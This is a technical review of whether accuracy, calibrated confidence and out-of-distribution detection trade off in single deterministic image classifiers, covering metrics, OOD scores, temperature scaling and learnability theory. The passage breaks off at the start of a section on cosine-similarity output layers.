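# Accuracy, calibrated uncertainty and out-of-distribution detection in a single neural network: does improving one cost another?

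## The three properties, how each is measured, and what counts as a trade-off

A neural network classifier assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one class from a fixed list. Its accuracy is the share of inputs it assigns to the right class. For many uses, accuracy alone is not enough. A doctor who receives an automated diagnosis also wants to know how likely it is to be right and whether the scan resembles anything in the training data. Calibration means that the classifier's probabilities are trustworthy, and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising unfamiliar inputs. Macêdo, Zanchettin and Ludermir (2022), in *Distinction Maximization Loss*, treat accuracy, uncertainty estimation and OOD detection as the essential measures of a classifier's robustness, and note that some OOD detection methods lower accuracy.

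Two methods can give better probabilities and better warnings: training several networks and comparing their answers, or running one network many times with random parts switched off. Both need several times as much computing for each prediction. A single deterministic network has one fixed set of weights (the numbers it learns in training) and gives its answer in one forward pass from input to output, without sampling or averaging. The class, the probability and the warning must therefore all come from the same computation. If weights that suit one of these purposes suit another badly, there is no second network to compensate.

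### From the input to the answer

Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *Unified uncertainty calibration*, describe such a classifier in two stages. The earlier layers turn an input $x$ into a vector of features, $h$. The last layer turns the features into logits, one raw score per class. In the usual linear last layer, the logit of class $k$ is

$$z_k = w_k^\top h + b_k,$$

where training fits the weights $w_k$ and the offset $b_k$ for each class. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

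$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The network predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence. For example, logits of 5, 0 and 0 give the first class a confidence of about 0.987.

A network is perfectly calibrated when, among all its predictions with confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ are correct. For example, 80 of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 should be correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) point out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that no finite sample can verify this exactly, because confidence varies continuously. Every measurement of calibration is therefore an approximation. Researchers normally measure calibration on in-distribution (ID) inputs, which come from the same distribution as the training data.

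Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs come from a different distribution than the training data. In most experiments they are images of classes absent from training, so none of the classes the network can choose is correct. A detector gives each input a score $S(x)$ and accepts it as in-distribution (ID) if $S(x) \ge \lambda$, where $\lambda$ is a threshold the user picks. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) follow the common practice of separating near OOD data, which closely resemble the training data, from far OOD data, which plainly differ from them. For a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, they count pictures of textures as far OOD.

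Low confidence is different from an OOD warning. In an example from Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz, a network trained on cows and camels should report low confidence for a photograph of a cow that is too blurry to recognise, but give a warning for a photograph of a screwdriver. Users commonly combine the two in a reject-or-classify rule, which abstains if the input looks too unusual and otherwise reports the class with its probability. A typical threshold rejects the most unusual 5% of ID inputs.

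This rule depends on all three properties. If the detector misses the screwdriver, the classifier can only label it cow or camel. Poor calibration gives the blurry animal a confidence that the user should not rely on, and low accuracy means more wrong answers on the inputs the detector accepts. A good score on one part can also hide a failure elsewhere. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a medical classifier that abstains on every image from a new scanner. Its accuracy on the images it accepts is excellent, but it accepts too few.

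### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps with weights in proportion to the size of the bins:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

where $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$ and $n$ is the number of all predictions. Lower is better. The weights keep a bin with a handful of predictions from counting as much as a bin with thousands, which *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) gives as the reason for preferring ECE to an unweighted sum.

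Suppose a network makes 100 predictions. It makes 60 at confidence 0.95 and gets 54 right, so accuracy in that bin is 0.90 and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.05. It makes the other 40 at confidence 0.70 and gets 24 right, so accuracy there is 0.60 and the gap is 0.10. Overall accuracy is 78%. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the predictions gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

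The result can depend heavily on the bins. If 32 of the 40 predictions at 0.70 were right instead, the network would be underconfident in that bin by 0.10, and the ECE would still be 0.07. But with all 100 of these predictions in one wide bin, the ECE would be only 0.01, because the average confidence of 0.85 almost matches the accuracy of 0.86. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes two further weaknesses: standard ECE uses only the most probable class, and its value falls as the test set grows even when calibration stays the same. Small differences in ECE between papers with different bins or test sets therefore mean little.

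ECE is also blind to whether the network is any use. With ten equally common classes, a network that gives every class a probability of 0.1 for every input has an accuracy of 10% and an ECE of zero. Two other common measures combine calibration with the ability to tell classes apart:

- Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the true class.
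- The Brier score is the average squared distance between the vector of probabilities and the correct answer, written as 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest.

Lower is better for each of these scores. A more accurate network tends to score better on them, so they can improve while ECE gets worse. Reporting only NLL could therefore hide a conflict between accuracy and calibration.

### Measuring OOD detection

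The standard measure of OOD detection is AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted as the threshold moves. AUROC is also the chance that a random ID input gets a higher score than a random OOD input, an interpretation that Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) also use in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

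If three ID inputs have scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two OOD inputs have scores of 0.7 and 0.5, there are six ID-OOD pairs. The ID inputs at 0.9 and 0.8 score higher than both OOD inputs, which accounts for four pairs. The ID input at 0.6 scores higher than the OOD input at 0.5 but lower than the one at 0.7. The ID input therefore scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%.

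AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores, whereas calibration depends on their size. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits. Its average confidence on the noise was 91%, which makes no sense as a probability of being right. But confidence still separated digits from noise with an AUROC of 90%, because most digits scored even higher.

AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a user must pick one, so many papers also report a result at a single threshold. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. TNR at 95% TPR is the share of OOD inputs that it correctly rejects at the same threshold, which equals 100% minus FPR95.

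A detector can improve on FPR95 and get worse on AUROC, so whether someone finds a trade-off can depend on which measure they use. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) compared two scores on one network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with pictures of house numbers (the SVHN dataset) as OOD inputs. The paper's new score improved FPR95 from 48.49% to 35.59% but slightly worsened AUROC, from 91.89% to 90.96%.

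### The standard OOD scores

A post-hoc detector computes its score from an already trained network without changing the weights. The oldest baseline is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is just the confidence:

$$S_{\mathrm{MSP}}(x) = \max_k p_k.$$

Its obvious difficulty is that confidence also falls for familiar inputs whose class is hard to determine. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, observed that this gets worse with hundreds of classes, because softmax spreads probability over classes that look alike. They proposed the largest logit instead:

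$$S_{\mathrm{max}}(x) = \max_k z_k.$$

On CIFAR-10 the change made almost no difference (an average AUROC of 90.22% against 90.08%). For a network trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, the average rose from 76.0% to 85.8%.

The energy score, which Liu and colleagues introduced, uses all the logits. They define the energy as

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_k e^{z_k/T},$$

usually with $T = 1$, and use $-E(x)$ as the score, so that ID inputs should again score higher. At $T = 1$ a short calculation connects the three scores: $\log S_{\mathrm{MSP}} = S_{\mathrm{max}} + E$. MSP, in other words, keeps only the difference between the largest logit and the negative energy, and loses the overall level of the logits. Compare logits of 5, 0 and 0 with logits of 10, 5 and 5. The softmax probabilities are identical, with a confidence of 0.987 in each case, but the largest logit doubles and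 the negative energy goes from about 5.01 to 10.01. Liu and colleagues found a real pair much like this: a CIFAR-10 image and a house number with confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, and negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11.

Whether the level of the logits is informative depends on training. *TriScore* (2026) still uses energy as a component, but first subtracts each class's average logit on ID data, because some classes get larger logits regardless of what the image shows.

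Distance scores skip the logits and work with the features. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean $\mu_c$ of the training features in each class $c$ and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that all classes share. The score is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean,

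$$S_{\mathrm{Mah}}(x) = \max_c\, -(h - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_c),$$

which is an ordinary squared distance after a correction for directions in which features vary a lot. It treats each class as a Gaussian cloud. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested that assumption and found that the features were not normally distributed. Their own score needs no such assumption. It scales each feature vector to length one, $u = h/\lVert h\rVert$, and measures the distance to the $k$-th nearest training example:

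$$S_{\mathrm{kNN}}(x) = -\lVert u - u_{(k)} \rVert.$$

They used $k = 50$ on CIFAR-10.

Sun and colleagues also show that a network's measured OOD performance depends on the score and the OOD data. They applied several post-hoc scores, which leave accuracy unchanged, to one network with an accuracy of 94.21%. Average AUROC ranged from 86.50% with Mahalanobis distance to 94.55% with nearest neighbours. The Mahalanobis score reached 97.80% with house numbers as the OOD data but 69.56% with photographs of places. A claim that OOD detection got worse is therefore incomplete without naming the score and the OOD data, and it is more convincing if several scores agree.

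### Temperature scaling and weight decay

Temperature scaling corrects confidence after training. It divides every logit by one positive number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A $T$ above 1 makes the network less confident. With $T = 2$, the logits 5, 0 and 0 give a confidence of about 0.86 instead of 0.987. The user chooses the $T$ that minimises NLL on labelled data held back from training. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that this is a convex problem with a single best answer as long as the network makes at least one mistake on the held-back data. If it makes none, the fit drives $T$ towards zero and confidence towards 1, which is a risk when the held-back set is small.

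Temperature scaling divides all logits by the same positive number. This doesn't change which logit is largest, so accuracy stays exactly the same, although the ranking of inputs by MSP can change. Mattei and Loureiro prove that it is the only linear transformation of the logits that never changes the predicted class. Guo and colleagues used it to reduce ECE from 16.53% to 1.26% for a 110-layer ResNet, a common type of image network, trained on CIFAR-100.

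Because adjusting a single number, the temperature, can remove so much miscalibration, a method that raises both accuracy and ECE may have raised ECE only by leaving the network with the wrong temperature. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) argues that temperature-scaling each network before comparing them removes a major confounder that can hide differences in their calibration.

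Weight decay acts during training. At every step it shrinks each weight a little, alongside the usual move that reduces the training loss $L$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta) - \eta\lambda\theta.$$

$\theta$ stands for the weights, $\eta$ for the learning rate (the step size) and $\lambda$ for the decay coefficient. Sun and colleagues used an initial learning rate of 0.1 and a coefficient of 0.0001, so decay removes one part in 100,000 of a weight at each step. Over 10,000 steps at that learning rate, a weight whose loss gradient stayed at zero would shrink by just under 10%.

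For plain stochastic gradient descent, the basic training rule in the formula above, *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (2017) shows that weight decay is the same as adding a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the loss. According to *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025), the two differ under more elaborate rules such as Adam, a popular rule that adapts the step size for each weight, and gradient descent with momentum. Two papers that report the same coefficient may therefore be regularizing their networks differently.

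### Three meanings of "trade-off"

Papers use the word "trade-off" for claims of very different strength, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for another.

An impossibility claim holds that no network can have both properties at the level each could reach alone. Only a proof can establish this, because experiments try a limited number of networks, but a single network that matches the best attainable result on both would refute it. *Calibration in One Go* (2026) discusses accuracy and calibration in terms of the Pareto front, the set of networks that one cannot improve in one respect without losing in the other. Many ordinary networks are not on the front. When Sun and colleagues replaced the usual training loss with a contrastive one, which pulls features of the same class together, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 94.21% to 95.07% and the average AUROC of their nearest-neighbour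 score rose from 94.55% to 97.93%. The contrastive network also trained for 500 passes through the data, against 100 for the ordinary one, so the loss may not account for all of the improvement. The result shows that the ordinary network could be improved on both measures, but not whether the two conflict for networks already on the front.

A more modest claim is that a particular training method, or more of one ingredient in it, improves one property but worsens another. The evidence for this claim is an experiment that changes one setting, keeps the rest fixed and repeats the training with different random starts. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) comes close to such an experiment. It varies the weight on a training term that lowers confidence on OOD examples, and plots accuracy against the OOD detection rate. Adding a term for calibration improved calibration but lowered accuracy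 at any given detection rate.

Such a trade-off need not be permanent. Late in the training of a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues found that test error fell from 29% to 27% while NLL got worse. They concluded that the network gained accuracy at the expense of good probabilities. In the same paper, temperature scaling, which adjusts a trained network's confidence using a single number, cut the ECE of that type of network from 12.67% to 0.96% with no loss of accuracy.

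Comparisons of whole methods are weaker evidence, since the methods usually differ in several ways at once. *VOLTA* (2026) reports a trade-off between OOD detection and calibration partly on this basis. With CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD data, its method reached an AUROC of 0.80, while two rivals reached 0.84 and 0.86 with considerably worse ECE. One of those rivals, Monte Carlo dropout, averages over many random passes and so is not a single deterministic network. The comparison is a reason for practitioners to check both AUROC and ECE, but it does not isolate the cause of the difference.

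Finally, a claim about a population of networks is that those better at one property tend to be worse at the other. Surveys of many trained networks provide direct evidence about this. Such a claim is useful for choosing among finished networks, but not for predicting what will happen after a change to one of them. Krumpl and colleagues criticise earlier surveys for mixing architectures of different sizes, because size can affect accuracy and OOD detection independently of training. Suppose a training change takes a small network from 70% to 72% accuracy and from 80% to 78% AUROC, and a large network from 80% to 82% accuracy and from 88% to 86% AUROC. Across the four networks, higher accuracy goes with better detection, even though the change improved accuracy and worsened detection at each size.

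## Theory: must the three conflict?

### Accuracy and calibration

Accuracy and calibration need not conflict in theory. A classifier that gave each class its true probability for the input would be perfectly calibrated. It would also be as accurate as possible, because it would always choose the most probable class. Any conflict between the two must come from the ways real networks fall short of this ideal.

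Part of the shortfall is easy to repair after training, because temperature scaling can correct overconfidence without changing any predicted class. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, work out what recalibration can and cannot achieve. They consider proper losses, which are lowest on average when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. NLL and the Brier score are both proper. Let $f(X)$ be the network's probabilities for an input, and let $C$ be the actual class frequencies among all inputs that receive those same probabilities. The average loss, or risk, then splits into two parts:

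$$\mathrm{Risk}(f) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[d(f(X), C)]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[e(C)]}_{\text{refinement error}}.$$

Here $d$ measures the gap between the stated probabilities and the actual frequencies, and $e$ measures how mixed the classes are among inputs with the same prediction. For the Brier score, $d$ is the squared distance and $e(C) = \sum_k C_k(1 - C_k)$. Berta and colleagues prove that the refinement error equals $\min_g \mathrm{Risk}(g \circ f)$, the lowest risk that any function $g$ of the network's probabilities can reach, so the best possible recalibration removes the calibration error but leaves the refinement error unchanged.

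Take a network with two classes that always gives its predicted class a probability of 0.9 but is right 80% of the time. Its Brier score is 0.34, of which 0.02 is calibration error and 0.32 is refinement error. Replacing 0.9 with 0.8 removes the calibration error. A better network might separate the inputs into an easy half, where 95% of its answers are right, and a hard half, where 65% are right. Its accuracy would still be 80%, but its refinement error would be 0.275. Recalibrating the first network cannot achieve this, because that network gives easy and hard inputs the same probabilities.

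Recalibration never has to lower accuracy in principle, but in practice it must be fitted on limited data. Matrix scaling, which multiplies the logits by a matrix of fitted weights, can change the predicted class, and Mattei and Loureiro warn that accuracy may drop as a result. Temperature scaling avoids this risk but corrects only one kind of error. Berta and colleagues prove that it removes all calibration error for a linear classifier of two equally common classes if the inputs of the classes form mirror-image Gaussian clouds. This need not hold for real networks, and Mattei and Loureiro cite a proof that the optimal correction is generally nonlinear even in very simple cases.

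Calibration error and refinement error can still reach their minimums at different epochs (passes through the training data), as Berta and colleagues found for a small ResNet on CIFAR-10. Their explanation is that once a network has learned to separate the training classes, it can lower its training loss further by becoming more confident. That confidence is too high on new images, although the network may still be getting better at telling the classes apart. This fits Guo and colleagues' earlier finding that test error fell late in training while NLL rose.

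Stopping at the lowest validation loss is then a compromise that minimises neither error. Berta and colleagues instead choose the epoch with the lowest validation loss after temperature scaling. They trained two types of image network ten times each on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. Their rule gave a lower test NLL than choosing the epoch by ordinary validation loss and applying temperature scaling afterwards. On 196 tabular datasets, the benefit was less clear for the small or easy ones. At least part of the apparent trade-off between accuracy and calibration therefore comes from the stopping rule.

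### Accuracy and OOD detection

OOD detection is harder to repair after training, because a post-hoc detector cannot recover information that the features have lost. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, illustrate the problem with two input variables, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The label is

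$$y = \mathrm{sign}(x_1)\cdot\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is usually 1 but occasionally −1, which flips the label. The best possible classifier is $\mathrm{sign}(x_1)$, and $x_2$ is of no use to it. Now the input $(1, 1000)$ arrives. Its second coordinate is 1,000 standard deviations from the mean, but the classifier treats it exactly like $(1, 0)$.

A network whose only feature is $\mathrm{sign}(x_1)$ is as accurate as possible. If 1% of labels are flipped, it can also be perfectly calibrated by always outputting a confidence of 0.99. But if the OOD inputs have ordinary values of $x_1$ and values of $x_2$ near 1,000, the feature has the same distribution for ID and OOD inputs, so every score computed from it has an AUROC of 50%. A detector that used $x_2$ directly would be almost perfect.

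This is an extreme case of feature collapse, in which a network maps clearly different inputs to nearly the same features. Van Amersfoort and colleagues write that feature collapse can benefit accuracy while harming OOD detection. The usual training loss doesn't prevent it, because the loss depends only on the predictions for training inputs. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz add that neural networks have a bias towards simple solutions, which removes information irrelevant to the classes.

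But the network in this example does not have to discard $x_2$. It could keep both $\mathrm{sign}(x_1)$ and $x_2$ as features and give $x_2$ a weight of zero in the last layer. Its predicted classes and probabilities would stay the same, and a distance score would now flag $(1, 1000)$. MSP, the maximum logit and the energy score would still miss it, because they use only the logits, which do not depend on $x_2$.

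One could train the network to respond to every change in its input, as van Amersfoort and colleagues propose with their method, DUQ. They acknowledge that this can make classification harder, since the network must represent changes that may have nothing to do with the class. With limited capacity, the loss of accuracy can be large. If the network has room for only one linear feature and must respond equally to both variables, the feature is $x_1 + x_2$. Its sign differs from $x_1$'s for a quarter of all inputs, so with 1% of labels flipped, accuracy falls from 99% to 74.5%. Room for a second feature removes this loss, but a smaller one remains because $x_2$ will correlate slightly with the label by chance in a finite training set, and the last layer may learn to use it.

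It is also unclear whether $(1, 1000)$ should trigger a warning. Van Amersfoort and colleagues point out that a wildly abnormal $x_2$ matters if it is a medical measurement, but not if it is the temperature on the surface of a distant planet. The training data are the same in both cases, so deciding requires outside knowledge. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz similarly ask whether a network that classifies shapes should be uncertain about a familiar shape in a new colour. They suspect that uncertainty estimation is impossible without strong assumptions about which differences matter.

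### Calibration and OOD detection

ECE normally covers only ID inputs, so two networks that give the same outputs on all of them have the same ECE, even if one gives every OOD input a confidence of 10% and the other 100%. Good calibration on ID data is therefore not evidence of sensible confidence on other inputs. Even milder changes in the data can worsen calibration. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* cites a large 2019 comparison in which both accuracy and calibration deteriorated under distribution shift.

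For one common family of networks, confidence far from the data is almost always wrong. ReLU networks use an activation function that replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values alone. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that their confidence approaches 100% along almost every direction away from the origin. The argument has three steps:

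1. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides. Within each region, the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant, $f(x) = Vx + a$.
2. If an input $x$ is multiplied by a growing number $\alpha$, it eventually enters one region and never leaves it.
3. From there on, the gap between any two logits changes in proportion to $\alpha$. One logit pulls ahead of all the others, and softmax turns the growing lead into a probability that approaches 1.

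The proof needs only a mild condition, that no two classes have identical rows in $V$.

Temperature scaling cannot prevent this. Suppose there are two classes and the gap between their logits grows by 0.5 per unit of distance. Confidence is then about 99.3% at a distance of 10. With $T = 2$, the network reaches the same confidence at a distance of 20, and it still approaches 100% beyond that.

Hein and colleagues also show that a radial basis function network becomes uncertain far from its training data. Each logit is a weighted sum of terms that shrink as the distance to a training example grows. Far away, all the logits are close to zero, so each of $K$ classes gets a probability of about $1/K$. Extreme confidence therefore comes from the architecture, not from classification itself. Layer normalization, which rescales the features of each input and is standard in transformers, also keeps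 the logits that follow it bounded, according to *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024).

For ReLU networks, Rashid and colleagues propose a change to the output layer called PreLoad. They add an extra class for OOD inputs, with the logit

$$z_{K+1} = w_{K+1}^\top h^2 + b_{K+1},$$

where $h^2$ is the feature vector with each entry squared and all the weights in $w_{K+1}$ are positive. The ordinary logits grow in proportion to the features, whereas this one grows with their square and must eventually overtake them. With a single feature, for example, an ordinary logit of $3h$ is ahead of an extra logit of $0.1h^2$ until $h = 30$ and behind it from then on. Rashid and colleagues prove that the extra class wins in almost every direction if the input is far enough away.

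Their experiments show that this guarantee matters little for ordinary OOD detection. They used random noise multiplied by 10,000 as far-away inputs. On this noise, FPR95 was at least 99.4% for networks trained in the usual way on five image datasets, and 0% for PreLoad. No real image looks like this noise, because pixel values have a fixed range. Hein and colleagues note that their theorem therefore does not directly apply to images.

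Results on more realistic OOD images suggest that the squared features matter much less there:

| FPR95, lower is better | Noise × 10,000, CIFAR-10 network | Realistic OOD images, CIFAR-10 network | Realistic OOD images, CIFAR-100 network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 100.0% | 51.1% | 77.2% |
| Gaussian clouds fitted to its features | 0.0% | 38.0% | 66.0% |
| Extra class with an ordinary logit | 20.0% | 5.7% | 27.5% |
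| PreLoad | 0.0% | 6.0% | 25.9% |

An extra class with an ordinary logit does about as well as PreLoad on the realistic images. Rashid and colleagues trained both on 300,000 additional images as examples of OOD data, and these images probably account for most of the improvement. The Gaussian method, which had no such examples, detects all of the far-away noise but is much worse on realistic images. Fixing confidence at extreme distances and detecting plausible OOD images are largely separate problems.

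Hein and colleagues instead change the training, penalising high confidence on noise images and on the worst-case inputs near them. They report that their networks were less confident than normally trained ones on noise and on several unrelated image datasets, with similar test error on the original task.

### How recalibration can change the OOD ranking

Two inputs to a network with three classes show how temperature scaling can reorder inputs by MSP:

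| Logits | MSP at $T = 1$ | MSP at $T = 2$ | Largest logit at $T = 1$ | Largest logit at $T = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0) | 0.965 | 0.787 | 4 | 2 |
| (3, 0, −21) | 0.953 | 0.818 | 3 | 1.5 |

The first input has the higher MSP at $T = 1$, but the second does at $T = 2$. Dividing all logits by the same number leaves the order by largest logit unchanged. Recalibration has put this pair in the wrong order if the first input is ID and the second OOD, and has corrected the order if the first is OOD and the second ID.

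The reason is clearest from a formula in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025):

$$\mathrm{MSP}_T = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \ne k} e^{-(z_k - z_j)/T}},$$

where $k$ is the top class. At a low temperature the sum depends mostly on the closest rival, which trails by 4 for the first input and by 3 for the second. At a higher temperature the number of serious rivals matters more, and the first input has two while the second has only one. With two classes there is only ever one rival, so the order cannot change.

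*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* concludes that reordering affects only a vanishingly small set of inputs, those whose sums are equal at the chosen temperature. That seems too strong, because a pair whose sums were equal at some lower temperature above 1 may already have changed order.

Two older papers suggest that raising the temperature often makes MSP a better OOD score. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) found that the top logit tends to lead by more for ID images, which raises their MSP, but that their remaining logits also tend to be more spread out, which lowers it. A high temperature suppresses the effect of the spread but keeps the effect of the lead. *The Open-World Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for OOD Intent Classification* (2022) observed the same wider spread in text, for ID inputs that are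 hard to distinguish from OOD ones, and proved that a temperature above 1 then favours the ID input. Overconfident networks need a temperature above 1 for calibration anyway, so recalibrating them may well improve detection in such cases.

But the temperature that suits detection may not suit calibration. The 2017 work examines temperatures up to 1,000. With ten classes and a top logit 10 above all the others, a temperature of 1,000 gives a confidence of about 10.1%, which is useless as a probability. The simple solution is to use one temperature for the reported probability and another for the OOD score, or to choose a score that temperature does not affect. *A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Organ Ultrasound Classification* (2026) takes the issue into account by using MSP from the unscaled logits as its main OOD score and reporting the temperature-scaled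 version separately.

### The separate-branch argument

One general argument against a strict conflict is that a larger network can contain both the best available classifier and the best available detector as separate branches, however different they are. From the same input, the first branch produces the class and its probability, and the second produces the OOD score. Both run in one forward pass, so this is still a single deterministic network, and it matches the classifier on accuracy and calibration and the detector on AUROC. If a smaller network cannot do this, the cause must lie in shared features, limited capacity or the training loss.

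Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, use the same construction, in which one function decides whether an input is ID and another assigns a class to the inputs that pass. They also formalize the question of whether the tasks conflict. A family of classifiers meets their compatibility condition if, for given ID data, it contains a single classifier that is nearly the best in the family both on that data and on every OOD distribution considered. They prove that if the inputs are bounded and there are finitely many possible ID distributions, a method can learn both tasks well if and only if this condition holds.

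The condition fails when ID and OOD data overlap. Suppose 10% of ID inputs and 10% of OOD inputs fall in a region where they cannot be told apart. Accepting inputs in that region lets through 10% of OOD inputs, while rejecting them turns away 10% of ID inputs, which count as errors in this theory. A separate branch does not help. But this is a trade-off between missed OOD inputs and false alarms, which arises whenever a detector's threshold is set. It does not show that a network must classify less accurately to rank ID inputs above OOD ones.

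The separate-branch argument shows that a good combined network exists if a good detector does, but not how to find that detector. As Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz note, a separate branch can use information that the classifier has discarded. But it still needs training, usually without OOD examples. The obvious approach is to model the distribution of ID inputs and flag any input to which the model assigns low density. According to Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, such models can take more resources to train and often perform worse than scores taken from a classifier. Features trained for classification are thus often the best available basis for detection, even though they may have collapsed.

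Experiments by Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz show that, even with a fixed classifier, results depend heavily on how well its output is combined with the detector's. They attached different detectors to one ImageNet classifier and rejected inputs above a threshold meant to exclude 5% of ID images. With the maximum logit, the error on ID test images was 25.2%, and the system wrongly accepted 77.2% of images from NINCO, a near-OOD dataset. With a Mahalanobis score, the figures were 34.1% and 30.8%. Because the classifier was the same in both systems, the apparent trade-off between accuracy and detection came from which images each system rejected. The Mahalanobis system's error was 24.9% on the images used to set the threshold, so it was probably rejecting far more than the intended 5% of the test images.

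Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz then replaced the hard threshold. They relabelled the most unusual 5% of validation images as "unknown" and fitted a function that turns the detector's score into one more logit, so that the known classes and "unknown" share the total probability. With a nearest-neighbour detector, this lowered the error on ID test images from 27.4% to 27.1% and their ECE from 7.3% to 6.5%. On iNaturalist, a far-OOD set of nature photographs, the error fell from 58.5% to 51.1%. However, both error and ECE rose on artificially corrupted ImageNet images. Still, all three properties improved on the ID and far-OOD images without any change to the classifier's weights, so part of the earlier shortfall came from how the outputs were combined.

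### When is OOD detection learnable?

Even with unlimited capacity and a separate branch, a detector may not be learnable from ID data alone. A detector is learnable if some method, given enough training examples, gets as close as desired to the best possible result for every pair of ID and OOD distributions under consideration. Fang and colleagues prove that no method can do this if any pair is allowed, essentially because the two distributions can overlap.

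Fang and colleagues show that, even without overlap, detection with fully connected networks is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about $10^{7398}$ possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, so the result offers little practical reassurance.

Garov and Chaudhuri strengthen the negative result. They disprove a conjecture of Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable whenever a perfect detector exists within a suitably simple family. Their counterexample is an extremely simple family of detectors that each accept every number between 0 and 1 except one. No finite set of ID examples is enough to identify the exception. They also show that if a share $\alpha$ of test inputs is OOD, no method can guarantee an expected error below $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ for all non-overlapping pairs. When half the inputs are OOD,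 this bound is 25%, compared with an error of 50% for guessing.

Far OOD data are easier to detect. Suppose every OOD input is more than a known distance $\tau$ from all possible ID inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri's detector, which accepts an input only if it lies within $\tau$ of a training example, then never accepts an OOD input, and it rejects fewer and fewer ID inputs as the training set grows. If the ID data also lie within a region of known size, one can calculate in advance how many training examples are enough. Near OOD data can also be learnable if they do not overlap with the ID data and one of the two densities changes smoothly. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors work in practice because real data and benchmarks have properties like these. Their main analysis leaves out class labels, so these theorems do not cover the effect of detection on accuracy.

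The detector for far OOD data resembles the nearest-neighbour score of Sun and colleagues, but that score measures distances between features rather than raw inputs. Using features makes the score practical, since the number of examples needed to cover a space can grow exponentially with its dimension. But the guarantee then holds only if the features keep ID and OOD inputs apart. If a network maps two distant images to the same features, the detector cannot distinguish them, however much ID data it has.

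## Experiments that change only the last layer: cosine scores, weight decay and separate retraining

Changing only the last layer is a good way to find out where a trade-off comes from, but the conclusions depend on whether the rest of the network is trained too. Training the whole network with a new last layer also changes the features, because the new layer alters their gradients. If researchers freeze the features and retrain only the last layer, any change in accuracy, calibration or detection must come from using the same features differently.

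### Scaled Cosine

Apart from the offset $b_k$, an ordinary logit equals $\lVert w_k\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert\cos\theta_k$, where $\theta_k$ is the angle between the feature vector and the weight vector of class $k$. It therefore mixes two lengths with a direction. Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani (2019), in *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity*, keep only the direction. Their method, Scaled Cosine, uses the logits

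$$z_k = s\cos\theta_k, \qquad \cos\theta_k = \frac{w_k^\top h}{\lVert w_k\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert}.$$

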